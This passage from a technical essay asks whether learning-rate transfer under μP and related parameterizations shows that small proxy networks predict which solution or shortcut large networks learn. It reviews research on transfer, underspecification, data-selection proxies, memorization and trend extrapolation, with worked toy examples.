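Hayou's proof of learning-rate transfer, the first for networks with many layers, makes the direction of the argument explicit. It has four steps:

1. Fix an input x and a number of training steps t. Because the network only multiplies and adds, its output on x after t steps is a polynomial in the learning rate, with coefficients that depend on the random starting weights.
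2. As width grows, each coefficient converges to a fixed number. This follows from Yang and Hu's general theorem about wide networks.
3. The loss is an average over outputs on the training examples, so the curve of loss against learning rate converges too.
4. The limiting curve reaches its lowest value at a finite rate above zero. If it does so at only one rate, the best rate at width n converges to that rate.

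The proof introduces the shared function at step 2 and derives the shared learning rate from it at step 4. It therefore supports inferring a shared rate from a shared function, but it gives no way to recover the function from an observed rate.

Step 2 holds for any input, including separating ones, so in this setting the rate and the solution are both stable. Hayou's formula for the output after one step can be applied to the two-cue data above. For an infinitely wide network with L trained layers, it gives

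f = η × L × (s + z)/2.

The best learning rate is 1/L, and the trained function is (s + z)/2. The random first-layer weights act as the gains. Averaged over enough units, they pass on both cues equally strongly, so g and h settle, as the defender of the shared limit expects. Here they settle at equal values, so the output is 0 when s = 1 and z = −1.

The proof covers a simpler setting than the networks people want to make forecasts about. Only the middle layers are trained, while the first and last keep their starting weights. Training uses gradient descent on the squared error over a fixed dataset, for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. Beyond the first step, Hayou also assumes that the limiting loss curve has a single lowest point. Experiments also showed transfer with nonlinear networks and Adam, which the proof does not cover.

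Linearity is the most serious restriction for questions about goals. A linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it can't model how training selects between a simple feature and a complicated one. Langosco and colleagues expect that selection to favor proxy goals.

When the optimum is flat, a copied learning rate can work well on a large model whose loss surface has changed a good deal, which limits what one can learn from successful transfer. In Hayou's experiments, the range of nearly optimal rates widened as training went on, until getting the order of magnitude right was enough. The same happens in the two-cue model. Getting the loss below 0.001 after one step requires a rate between about 0.96 and 1.04, but after 20 steps any rate from about 0.15 to 1.85 will do. Even if the wide model's curvature were 1.8 instead of 1, copying the narrow model's rate of 1 would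 leave a loss below 0.0001 after 20 steps.

### Transfer in every parameterization

If transfer were a signature of the μP limit, it should fail in networks that lack that limit. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, report that it does not. They trained tens of thousands of language models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, under four parameterizations: standard, NTK, μP and mean-field. Each layer had the learning rate

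η_layer = β × γ_layer × (n/1,024)^(−c),

where n is the width. The exponent c comes from theory and differs between layers and parameterizations. The constants γ do not depend on width. Everett and colleagues tuned them at width 1,024, separately for the embedding, hidden and output layers, and then reused them at every other width. Loss improved substantially at all sizes in all four parameterizations, with one exception. In mean-field models above 2 billion parameters, the gradients became smaller than a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Correcting this removed the problem.

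Everett and colleagues conclude that every parameterization allows hyperparameter transfer if each layer's learning rate scales properly. However, they swept the overall rate β again at each size, so only the ratio between the layers' rates transferred. The four parameterizations also amount to two, because with suitable learning rates, standard and NTK networks train identically apart from rounding errors, as do μP and mean-field networks. After the team corrected the problem with Adam, the two parameterizations in each pair performed about equally well.

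Two families are still enough for the argument. They differ mainly in the output layer, where standard networks start with larger weights. Under Yang and Hu's assumptions, standard and NTK networks cannot stably learn features, whatever the learning rate in each layer. Everett and colleagues replace one of these assumptions with a weaker one, under which such networks can learn features. Whichever assumption is right, tuned settings transferred in a family to which the μP limit does not apply. Each family might have its own shared solution, but a developer can't tell from transfer alone which limit, if any, describes the network.

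Developers also have a reason to stop using μP. With tuned constants in both families, the second-largest standard model reached a lower loss than the largest μP model, despite having only 57% as many parameters.

### Stable rates when the outputs have no limit

Most large models use conventional settings, in which all layers share one learning rate and developers retune it at each size. For these models, infinite-width theory predicts that training becomes unstable if the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the network's width, and that the features stop changing if it shrinks like 1/n. In practice, the best rate often shrinks only like 1/√n, and the networks still learn features well.

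Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. A classifier or language model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With squared error on the logits, the correction that training sends back through the network is the logit minus its target, so a huge logit causes a huge correction and training diverges. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for such models, the correction is the predicted probability minus the target, so its size can never exceed 1, however large the logits get.

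For conventional networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to n^(−α), they prove that cross-entropy gives three regimes:

- If α is at least 1, everything stays bounded, but feature learning vanishes as width grows.
- If α is at least ½ but below 1, the logits grow like n^(1−α), while the loss, the gradients and the hidden activity stay bounded.
- If α is below ½, training breaks down.

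Squared error has no middle regime. At α = ½, where the learning rate scales as 1/√n with width n, the hidden layers learn features by the same amount at every width, but learning in the input layer fades as width grows. Haas and colleagues' experiments agreed with this: the best learning rate, measured in units of 1/√n, stayed roughly constant across widths for image classifiers and for GPT-style language models trained by stochastic gradient descent.

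In this family of models, the base learning rate is stable, but the outputs have no finite limit as width grows. Going from width 256 to 16,384 multiplies the scale of the logits by 8. When one of two answers leads by 1 on the logit scale, the softmax gives it a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 8 raises that to about 99.97%. Haas and colleagues suggest that this growth may partly explain why neural networks are often overconfident.

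The ranking of the answers could settle even as the gaps between their logits widen, so growing logits do not show that networks of different widths choose different rules. But Yang and Hu's guarantee about separating inputs requires the outputs to converge, and here they don't. The experiments suggest a reason for the stable rate that has little to do with the solution. The best rate was often close to the largest one at which training stays stable, and that threshold depends on the size of the updates to the hidden activity.

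The same paper limits what one can conclude from the Everett experiments. Everett and colleagues recommended combining conventional initial weights with μP learning rates, but under this scheme the best learning rate did not transfer on image data. It fell as networks got wider, with both Adam and plain gradient descent, although the largest stable rate stayed constant. Haas and colleagues found that the alignment between weight updates and incoming activity depended little on width, which implies that the logits in this scheme also grow without bound. They still recommend μP's learning rates for scaling width, and they describe the exact conditions for transfer as poorly understood. So transfer can occur without a shared limit, but it seems less dependable there. This is modest evidence for the shared-limit view, since it makes a stable rate under μP less likely to be an accident.

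### Stable rates as training gets longer

A proxy model differs from its target in more than width. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, combined μP with a method for keeping weights, activity and gradients near a size of 1 at the start of training. They then swept the learning rate while varying width, training length, batch size (the number of examples per update) and depth. The best rate was constant across width and roughly constant across the other three, though it drifted more with depth than with training length or batch size.

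The result for training length is the strongest evidence for this view. A model that trains for longer learns more, so its function changes even if its best learning rate does not. An agent might first learn only to move right and later learn to recognize coins. If the best rate is the same for short and long runs, we can't use it to determine which stage a run has reached.

This shows that the best learning rate can stay the same as training gets longer, even though the solution certainly changes. That stability has limits, as Kim and colleagues' correction for longer runs shows. The finding does not contradict Yang and Hu's theorem, which compares networks of different widths after the same number of steps.

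Blake and colleagues also found that μP alone often fails to keep the best learning rate stable across widths. The sweeps in *Tensor Programs V* used a constant learning rate and many passes over the same data, which made transfer look better than it is. When Blake and colleagues switched to a typical setup for training Llama, Meta's family of language models, the best rate drifted with width. They restored transfer by removing the trainable weights from the normalization layers and making weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) independent of the learning rate.

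Both setups used μP, so the parameterization did not determine whether the learning rate transferred. Weight decay helped determine it, and is also thought to influence which solution a network learns. Blake and colleagues judged their changes by loss and by the stability of the best settings. A change could improve both without making the networks more alike on separating inputs, and could even make them less alike.

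Blake and colleagues depart further from the theory in their treatment of embeddings. They found that the best multiplier on μP's constant embedding learning rate drifted with width, and that scaling the rate like 1/√n fixed the drift. With the new rule, models of width 2,048 matched the loss of models of width 4,096 under the old one. They give no theoretical justification for the rule and describe it as a slight deviation from μP. Over a fixed number of steps, training under this rule would leave the embeddings of an infinitely wide network unchanged, whereas μP requires every layer to learn. The μP limit therefore does not strictly apply to the version that transfers better.

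### Equal performance, different behaviour

Developers usually judge transfer by whether the large model reaches a low loss, but a low loss leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To test for this, they held the model design and the data fixed, varied an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and confirmed that held-out performance stayed the same. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one behaviour.

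Models that had looked equivalent performed differently on these tests in every application the team tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If the new inputs were simply harder, one would expect all the models to get worse by a similar amount, but they did not. Even runs that differed only in their random seed could rely on different shortcuts.

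D'Amour and colleagues list step-size schedules, which set how the learning rate changes during training, among the choices that people make for convenience and that can alter a model's behaviour in use without affecting its held-out performance. Although any learning rate between 0 and 2 leads to the same final weights in the two-cue model, the learning rate may influence which solution training finds in real networks. Keeping it near the value that minimizes loss could therefore also affect which rule a network learns.

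Equal performance is more informative about what two models have learned in some cases than others. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information the image otherwise lacks, in which case the most accurate classifier has to use them, and two classifiers with the best possible accuracy would share the flaw. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, equal reward in training is no evidence of which goal an agent has learned.

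These experiments compared models of one size, trained with ordinary pipelines instead of μP. A random seed usually determines the order of the training examples as well as the starting weights, so the disagreements don't refute Yang and Hu's theorem, which holds the order fixed. They do show that the practical pipelines of the time did not come close to ensuring that models with equal performance would behave the same way.

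In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately searched for alternative solutions. They trained several models together on the same data and penalized any two models for being sensitive to the same changes in the input. A second penalty kept the models from avoiding the first simply by responding to patterns that never occur in natural images. On a task of answering questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different parts of the image.

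They also define a degree of underspecification for a dataset and a class of models. This is the fraction of the class's volume occupied by the largest set of models that all have low training and validation error but disagree with one another on data from outside the training distribution. The two-cue model shows how such a set arises. Every function ws + (1 − w)z fits the training data perfectly, but its output on the input s = 1, z = −1 is 2w − 1, which can be any number depending on w.

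The experiment shows that solutions using different cues exist, but not that ordinary training would find them at different widths. Teney and colleagues note that different starting weights alone do not always produce models that differ much, and that their method uncovered predictive features that standard training ignores. This could give some support to the idea of a shared limit, because if standard training reliably ignores certain features, it has a strong preference that might be the same at every size. Teney and colleagues conclude that performance on familiar data can't be used to choose a model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

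Language models provide a more recent example of similar results from different training. Blake and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, one with their method and one with conventional settings. The first had a higher loss for most of the run and caught up only towards the end. Its final benchmark scores were close to those of the conventional model, for example 29.0 against 29.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 53.4 against 52.4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Blake and colleagues think the loss curves hint at a fundamentally different path through training. Neither the curves nor the benchmarks show whether the two models would resolve ambiguous data differently.

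### "Not relevant to safety"

The relevance of μP to AI safety was discussed directly in April 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC retracted some earlier scepticism about the theory of neural networks. LawrenceC calls μP perhaps the clearest practical application of modern deep learning theory, but maintains that a theory of which particular features networks learn is far from established.

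One commenter who had read up on μP expected it to be useful for tuning but doubted that it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. They thought it just solves for the values that keep the size of a network's activity stable. Someone replied, largely agreeing, that "muP by itself is not relevant to safety", except insofar as it stops people from using the NTK as their toy model of a neural network, which people probably weren't doing anyway. They added that μP was brought up to show that deep learning theory has had at least one concrete success. This wording suggests that LawrenceC wrote the reply.

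The commenter's description leaves out that μP keeps every layer's features changing during training. The NTK parameterization also keeps activations at a stable size, but it doesn't do this. The reply's exception is therefore more important than its tone suggests, because someone who studies shortcuts in a model with fixed features could reach the wrong conclusion about networks that learn their own features.

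Even so, the reply seems right about μP itself, because the scaling rules are the same whatever the training data. They prescribe a hidden-layer learning rate proportional to 1/n whether the agent's coin is always at the right-hand end or moves around, so they can't be used to predict which goal the agent will learn in either case. The infinite-width function does depend on the data, so a prediction about goals would have to come from analysing that function or testing networks close to it. The post doesn't rule out such work, and recommends that mathematically minded newcomers study mean-field theory and Tensor Programs.

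## The view that small models predict only what has been checked across sizes

On a third view, which relies on measurement instead of theory, a small model can be good evidence about a large one, but only for a property that someone has measured at several sizes. To forecast how often a large model will follow a shortcut, a developer needs to know how shortcut use changes with size, and a stable learning rate doesn't show that.

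König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make the general case for this view by treating questions about training as questions about cause and effect. Let ψ be the recipe for training a large model, a some change to the recipe, and y an outcome such as a benchmark score. The effect of the change is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y with a | ψ] − E[y without a | ψ],

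where E is the average over repeated runs. Experiments on proxy models estimate the same difference for a scaled-down recipe, ψ′. Training more proxies makes that estimate more precise, but it can't reveal how far the effect under ψ′ is from the effect under ψ. König and colleagues conclude that only further experiments at a larger scale can establish this. Proxies do have a good record at predicting the loss of larger models. In one case they cite, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation.

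A small increase in size can reverse a result. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited body of text during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, models with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats (a standard unit of loss for language models). More runs at the smaller size would improve the estimate of an option's advantage at that size, but not the estimate of how that advantage changes at the larger size.

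### Whether data affect small and large models alike

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data has similar effects on models of different sizes. On each of 10 datasets, including Wikipedia, books and several selected by algorithms, they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and proxies with as few as 40 million. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the training datasets that led to low loss in the proxies also did so in the reference model.

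The proxies' losses generally tracked those of the reference model. The correlation was strong even for proxies with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computation to train than the reference model. For the smallest proxies, which took 370 times less, it stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. On two tests of common sense, some proxies did no better than random guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the reference model.

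These results are about average loss. When Khaddaj and colleagues compared losses on individual test items, the correlation was high for the great majority of items in HellaSwag, one of the common-sense tests, but weaker for items in SQuAD.

Even when results from small and large models are highly correlated, the two can also follow a shortcut at very different rates. Suppose a small model trained separately on three datasets follows a shortcut on 20%, 40% and 60% of separating inputs, and a large model trained on the same datasets does so on 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, and the small model's results correctly identify the best dataset, but they understate the large model's use of the shortcut every time. Correcting for this requires measurements on some large models.

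Khaddaj and colleagues also used image classifiers of many widths to estimate how much each training image influences individual predictions. They then used these estimates to predict the largest network's loss on particular test images after training on different subsets of the data. On ImageNet, estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as estimates from the largest network, with an average rank correlation of 0.19 against 0.21. This suggests that networks of different widths draw on similar examples. But both correlations are low, so much of what determines individual predictions could still differ between sizes.

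### How often small runs pick the better dataset

Developers who use small models as proxies to choose training data mainly need to rank the datasets correctly. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models give the right ranking. They trained 1,050 language models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced better small models also produced better models with 1 billion parameters. The outcome was again an average, the mean score on 10 multiple-choice tests.

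Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training one this small takes only about 2% of the computation of a full-size run. This is very useful for choosing data, but it still means about 60 wrong choices out of 300. Some of the errors may be noise, because the scores of full-size runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests.

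How reliably small models predicted the ranking of datasets at full size depended heavily on the test and the score. On ARC Easy, a test of school science, they could predict the ranking with about 100,000 times less computation than the full-size runs. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing gave a useful prediction without partly training the full-size models. On two coding tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for ranking datasets, but the probability they gave to the correct answer predicted about 80% of the full-size comparisons. A relation measured for one test or score therefore can't simply be assumed for another, and shortcut use would need its own measurements.

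Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that fit a trend through several sizes and extrapolate it. Extrapolation should in principle beat ranking datasets at a single size, which fails whenever one dataset overtakes another between the small and the large scale. None of the methods made better decisions than single-size ranking for the same amount of computation.

### How a proxy's learning rate changes its verdict

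*DataDecide* set learning rates with a formula based on model size and used the same settings for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this can distort the comparison, since developers tune the final model for whichever dataset they choose. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version of DCLM with more duplicates removed. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best. DCLM gave better loss and benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better on both at the higher rate.

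Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η × A + ½η² × C,

where A measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and C measures the curvature of the validation loss along the step. Say one dataset has A = 1 and C = 4, and another has A = 0.9 and C = 2. At η = 0.05 the first dataset lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by 0.0425. At η = 0.2 the reductions are 0.12 and 0.14, so the ranking has flipped.

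When the learning rate η is very small, the curvature term hardly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each dataset, in a project of more than 20,000 training runs. They measured average validation loss and average benchmark scores. The rank correlation between proxies and tuned large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001.

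A proxy can train at nearly the best learning rate for its own loss and still lead to the wrong conclusion about data, while a proxy with a deliberately poor rate leads to a better one. This counts against treating learning-rate transfer as a sign that a proxy is trustworthy. Wang and colleagues also proved that, in wide enough models with low enough learning rates, the ranking of two datasets very probably matches the ranking at infinite width. The proof uses the limit that these models share, but it applies to random-feature models, whose features stay fixed during training.

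Very low learning rates may not help with ambiguous data, because a network trained at a hundredth of the usual rate might not properly learn either rule before training ends.

### Which passages a large model memorizes

Research on memorization gives a more direct test of predictions about individual inputs. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages a 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The table gives two measures for some of the smaller models. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the largest model also memorized. Recall is the share of the largest model's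 memorized passages that the smaller model also memorized.

| Parameters of smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

A large model almost certainly memorized any passage that a small one did, but it may also have memorized passages that the small one did not. Developers mostly want assurance that a model will not memorize a private passage, so missing these passages (low recall) is a more serious problem than raising false alarms (low precision). Biderman and colleagues concluded that much smaller models are not viable for this purpose. Small models would be similarly poor at ruling out an unwanted shortcut if large models learn shortcuts that small ones do not.

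Predicting which passages a large model will memorize in its main training run is still an open problem, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics. There has been more progress on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. The largest model memorized 93 to 95% of the passages that the smallest one did, along with many others, the same one-sided pattern as in Pythia.

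Borkar and colleagues made better predictions by training a classifier to recognize the kinds of passage that the smallest model memorized, instead of using that model's memory directly as the forecast. The classifier used features such as how predictable a passage is before fine-tuning and how much one training step on it reduces the loss. They then used the classifier to predict what the largest model would memorize. The table below gives the chance that the classifier scored a randomly chosen memorized passage above a randomly chosen unmemorized one, where guessing would give 0.5.

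| Fine-tuning data | Score for the largest model |
|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.965 |
| The Stack (computer code) | 0.909 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 0.734 |

This is good evidence that small models can sometimes predict how a model 28 times their size will behave on individual inputs. The method works much better for web pages than for conversations, but only the comparison with the large model could show this.

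The overall amount of memorization followed a simpler pattern, growing as a power of model size with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83. Going from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters therefore multiplies the memorization rate by roughly 4 to 16. The small model's rate would badly underestimate the large model's, but the trend across sizes is regular.

### A setting that needed its own scaling rule

Learning-rate transfer does not show that everything important about a network is stable across widths, because other settings can fail to transfer. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) reports one such setting, the prior precision λ in the Laplace approximation. This method estimates how uncertain a trained network's predictions are by replacing its single set of weights with a bell-shaped distribution around them. A larger λ narrows the distribution, which lowers the estimated uncertainty.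 Finding the best λ for a large network takes a lot of compute, so it would help to find it on a small one.

For networks trained under μP on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best values of λ at widths 128 and 4,096 differed by 4.75 bits with the usual prior, a factor of about 27. For networks with conventional settings, the difference was only 1.75 bits, a factor of about 3.4. So the best λ changed more with width under μP than under conventional settings.

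The reason is that λ acts on predictions through a kernel,

K_n = J_n S_n J_nᵀ.

Here J_n is how much the output changes when each weight changes, and S_n is how far the prior lets each weight vary relative to the others. The usual prior lets all weights vary equally, and K_n can then grow without bound as the network gets wider. Bergna and colleagues instead give each group of weights a factor t, derived from μP's scaling rules, and a prior precision of λ/t². This reduced the gap on MNIST to 0.25 bits, or a factor of about 1.2. The trained networks were unchanged, so the whole improvement came from the new prior.

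They also proved that with this prior the kernel converges as width grows, and that the best λ converges if the limiting curve has a single lowest point. Their proof of kernel convergence covers fully connected networks after a fixed number of training steps, evaluated on a fixed set of inputs. This gives the shared-limit view some support, because the new rule comes from the same theory as μP. Even so, the stability of λ could not be inferred from that of the learning rate, and it needed a separate derivation and separate experiments.

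Some of those experiments tested decisions about individual inputs. In one, a narrow network ranked unlabelled digits by how informative their labels would be. With the new prior, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 with those of the wide network, compared with 0.07 for conventional networks with the usual prior. Bergna and colleagues proved that two sufficiently wide networks make the same decision if the best option in the limit is strictly better than every alternative. These decisions depend on how uncertain the networks are, so agreement on them does not show that the networks would learn the same rule from ambiguous data.

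### Extrapolating a trend instead of copying a value

A measured relation between sizes can be useful even when the property itself changes. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, applied this idea to the learning rate. They found the best rate for conventionally parameterized models at four sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted the formula

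best rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the same data, a model with 12 billion parameters should then have a best rate about 42% lower than one with 1 billion. The team used the formula to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Both did better on benchmarks than models whose settings came from a single proxy through an extended version of μTransfer.

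The same approach could in principle work for shortcuts. Suppose a team trains networks at three widths on ambiguous data and measures shortcut use, the share of separating inputs on which a network follows the shortcut. The averages are 0.70 at width 256, 0.60 at width 512 and 0.55 at width 1,024. Each doubling of the width, n, halves the distance from 0.50, so the three values fit the curve

shortcut use = 0.50 + 51.2/n.

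At width 8,192 this gives about 0.51. Copying the value from the narrowest network would give 0.70.

Convergence can justify extrapolating from small networks, but not copying their values. If shortcut use approaches a limit as width grows, the team can use the trend to estimate how far it will still be from that limit at width 8,192. Copying the value from width 256 assumes that shortcut use doesn't change above that width, which the other two measurements already contradict. As in the two-cue model, a constant best learning rate would not reveal the trend.

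However, convergence alone does not determine how quickly the gap shrinks. When Vyas and colleagues measured this for loss, the speed varied between tasks and was often far from 1/n. Suppose the gap in shortcut use shrinks like 1/√n instead. The curve 0.40 + 4.8/√n matches the values at widths 256 and 1,024 and gives 0.61 at width 512, where the team measured 0.60. At width 8,192 it predicts 0.45. The two curves differ by only about 0.01 at the widths the team measured, but only the 1/n curve predicts that the largest network follows the shortcut more often than not.

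Variation between random seeds makes the curves even harder to tell apart. Suppose shortcut use has a standard deviation of 0.10 among networks of the same width, and the team trains four networks at each width. Even if the 1/n curve has the right form, the 95% range for the prediction at width 8,192 runs from about 0.39 to 0.62. This range excludes 0.70, but the team still couldn't tell which rule the large network would follow more often. Separating the two curves would take hundreds of networks at each width.

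The fit also applies only to the data and training procedure that produced it. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. If the large network's data include even a few examples that separate the two rules, shortcut use could approach a very different limit. The same could happen if the network trains for longer, as large models usually do.

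A sudden transition would make the fit fail without any warning in the data. Suppose only networks wider than about 3,000 units can learn to recognize the intended cue. Shortcut use would follow the curve down to 0.52 and then might drop to 0.05, but the measurements up to width 1,024 would be the same. A test at width 4,096 would reveal this transition, but not one at width 6,000. Some transitions may look sudden only because the measurement is coarse. In those cases, recording how strongly a network prefers one rule, as well as which rule it follows, might reveal the change earlier. Answer probabilities similarly revealed differences on Magnusson and colleagues' coding tests that accuracy missed.

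## Whether what fixes the learning rate also fixes the solution

As networks get wider, the best learning rate usually stops changing at a much smaller width than the loss does, which *Tensor Programs V* noted without explaining. If learning rates transferred simply because networks of every width learn nearly the same function, both should stop changing at about the same width. Some part of training must therefore converge at smaller widths and fix the learning rate, while the rest keeps changing with width. A stable learning rate would be good evidence about how large models resolve ambiguous data only if the part that converges at smaller widths also determined how they resolve it.

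### Three gaps between narrow and infinitely wide networks

Ghosh and colleagues compare two curves of final loss against learning rate, one for a network of width n and one for an infinitely wide network. They use three numbers:

- The loss gap, a_n, is the difference in height between the lowest points of the two curves.
- The hyperparameter gap, b_n, is the distance between the learning rates at which those lowest points occur.
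- The transfer gap, c_n, is the extra loss the infinitely wide network incurs if it trains at the narrow network's best rate instead of its own.

Suppose the infinitely wide network reaches a loss of 3.00 at its own best learning rate and 3.002 at the rate copied from a network of width 256. The narrower network reaches 3.20. The loss gap between the two networks is 0.20, and the transfer gap from copying the rate is 0.002, a hundredth as large.

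Convergence alone guarantees some transfer. If the two curves never differ by more than a_n, the narrow network's best rate must lie where the limiting curve is within 2a_n of its minimum, so the transfer gap shrinks at least as fast as the loss gap. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer "fast" when the transfer gap shrinks strictly faster than the loss gap. They assume that the limiting curve is bowl-shaped near its minimum, which makes the transfer gap proportional to the square of the hyperparameter gap, b_n. Transfer is then fast when b_n shrinks faster than √a_n. They also prove that, for large enough budgets, tuning a narrow network and copying its settings beats tuning the large one directly exactly when transfer is fast.

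Transfer in language models can be very fast. Kalra and Barkeshli's fitted curves for GPT-style models under μP imply that the ratio c_n/a_n falls like n^(−2.64), or about sixfold each time the width doubles.

But a small ratio does not show that the networks are alike, because it can be small when a_n is large. Networks can also be alike when the ratio isn't small. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, give an example in which one layer of a linear network is trained. When the training inputs all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the loss gap and the transfer gap both shrink like 1/n^T after T training steps. After three steps, for example, doubling the width makes both gaps eight times smaller. Networks of different widths soon perform almost identically, but transfer isn't fast, because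 the transfer gap shrinks no faster than the loss gap.

Fast transfer is therefore a sign that width still makes a real difference to the loss. Very wide networks could still approach a shared limit, but this counts against the idea that transfer works in practice because the proxy model has already learned nearly the same function as the target.

### A task on which the best rate keeps drifting

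μP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues prove that transfer is fast in one simple case, a model with fixed random features and a penalty on large weights. There the loss gap and the gap in the best penalty shrink at least like 1/n, and the transfer gap shrinks at least like 1/n².

Ghosh and colleagues then describe a task with slow transfer. A network with one hidden layer must classify random points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a sphere that contains half of them. Under μP with Adam, the best learning rate appeared to approach a limit but kept drifting upwards as the networks got wider. The hyperparameter gap shrank only about as fast as √a_n, the slowest speed their theory allows. They suspect that the target function causes the slow transfer, because a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to get a low error on it. Networks of practical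 width may therefore not follow the infinite-width limit closely.

On this task, a developer would see from a learning-rate sweep that narrow and wide networks were training differently. But the network could predict the labels only by learning about the sphere. If the experimenters had added an input that always equalled the label during training, the network could have reached a low loss without learning anything about the sphere, and the best learning rate would probably have stopped drifting with width. The sweep would then no longer show any difference in what narrow and wide networks had learned about the sphere. Nobody seems to have run this variant.

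### A few leading directions and a remainder

To explain why transfer is fast on ordinary data, Ghosh and colleagues split each training update into parts. Take one layer, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to its weight matrix and δW the change that one step makes to that matrix. For a small step, the change in loss is about the sum of the products of their matching entries. That sum also equals the sum of the eigenvalues of

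S = ½(GᵀδW + δWᵀG).

Each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction in the layer's input space. If a small layer has eigenvalues −0.050, −0.030, −0.004 and −0.002, the step lowers the loss by 0.086, and the two leading directions account for 0.080 of that. The leading part of the loss reduction is the sum of the k largest contributions across all layers and steps, and the remainder is the rest of the reduction.

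This method works only if the steps are smooth, but real training oscillates, so Ghosh and colleagues apply it to a moving average of the weights. The averaged model performs at least as well as the original, and the sum of the contributions matches its true loss almost exactly.

They hypothesize that the leading part and its best learning rate both converge quickly as width grows. The remainder keeps improving with width, but near the optimum it depends so little on the learning rate that it barely changes the best rate for the total.

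They tested this on a four-layer Llama-style language model, trained with Adam under μP on WikiText-103, at widths from 128 to 2,048. At every width, the learning rate tuned at width 128 did essentially as well as the best rate for that width. The part of the loss that more width can remove shrank only as n^(−0.52), where n is the width, so a sixteenfold increase in width left about a quarter of it. With k = 60, the leading part was nearly identical at all widths throughout training and made up most of the loss reduction. Sixty directions are almost half of those available at width 128 but only 3% of those at width 2,048. The benefit of extra width came mostly from the remainder, especially late in training.

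Ghosh and colleagues also chose k separately for each width. The leading part then reached its minimum near that of the total loss, and the remainder was fairly flat there, as the hypothesis requires. They call this evidence qualitative because measuring the convergence rates would require very fine sweeps at every width.

The pattern was weaker with Muon, a newer optimizer that reshapes each update to have roughly the same strength in many directions. The leading part matched across widths only up to about 10 directions, and the loss reduction was spread over many more. The best learning rate shifted more with width, and wide models did noticeably worse at the rate copied from width 128, although Muon gave better losses overall. Ghosh and colleagues also tried Dion, a related optimizer that can limit how many directions it equalizes. Capping that number at 128 made transfer much better,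 but the split between the leading directions and the remainder looked similar to Muon's, so the hypothesis does not yet explain this improvement well.

These results give the shared-limit view mixed support. The part of training that produces most of the loss reduction matches across widths. But the best learning rate depends mainly on that part, so it is little evidence about the rest.

### Easy images and hard images

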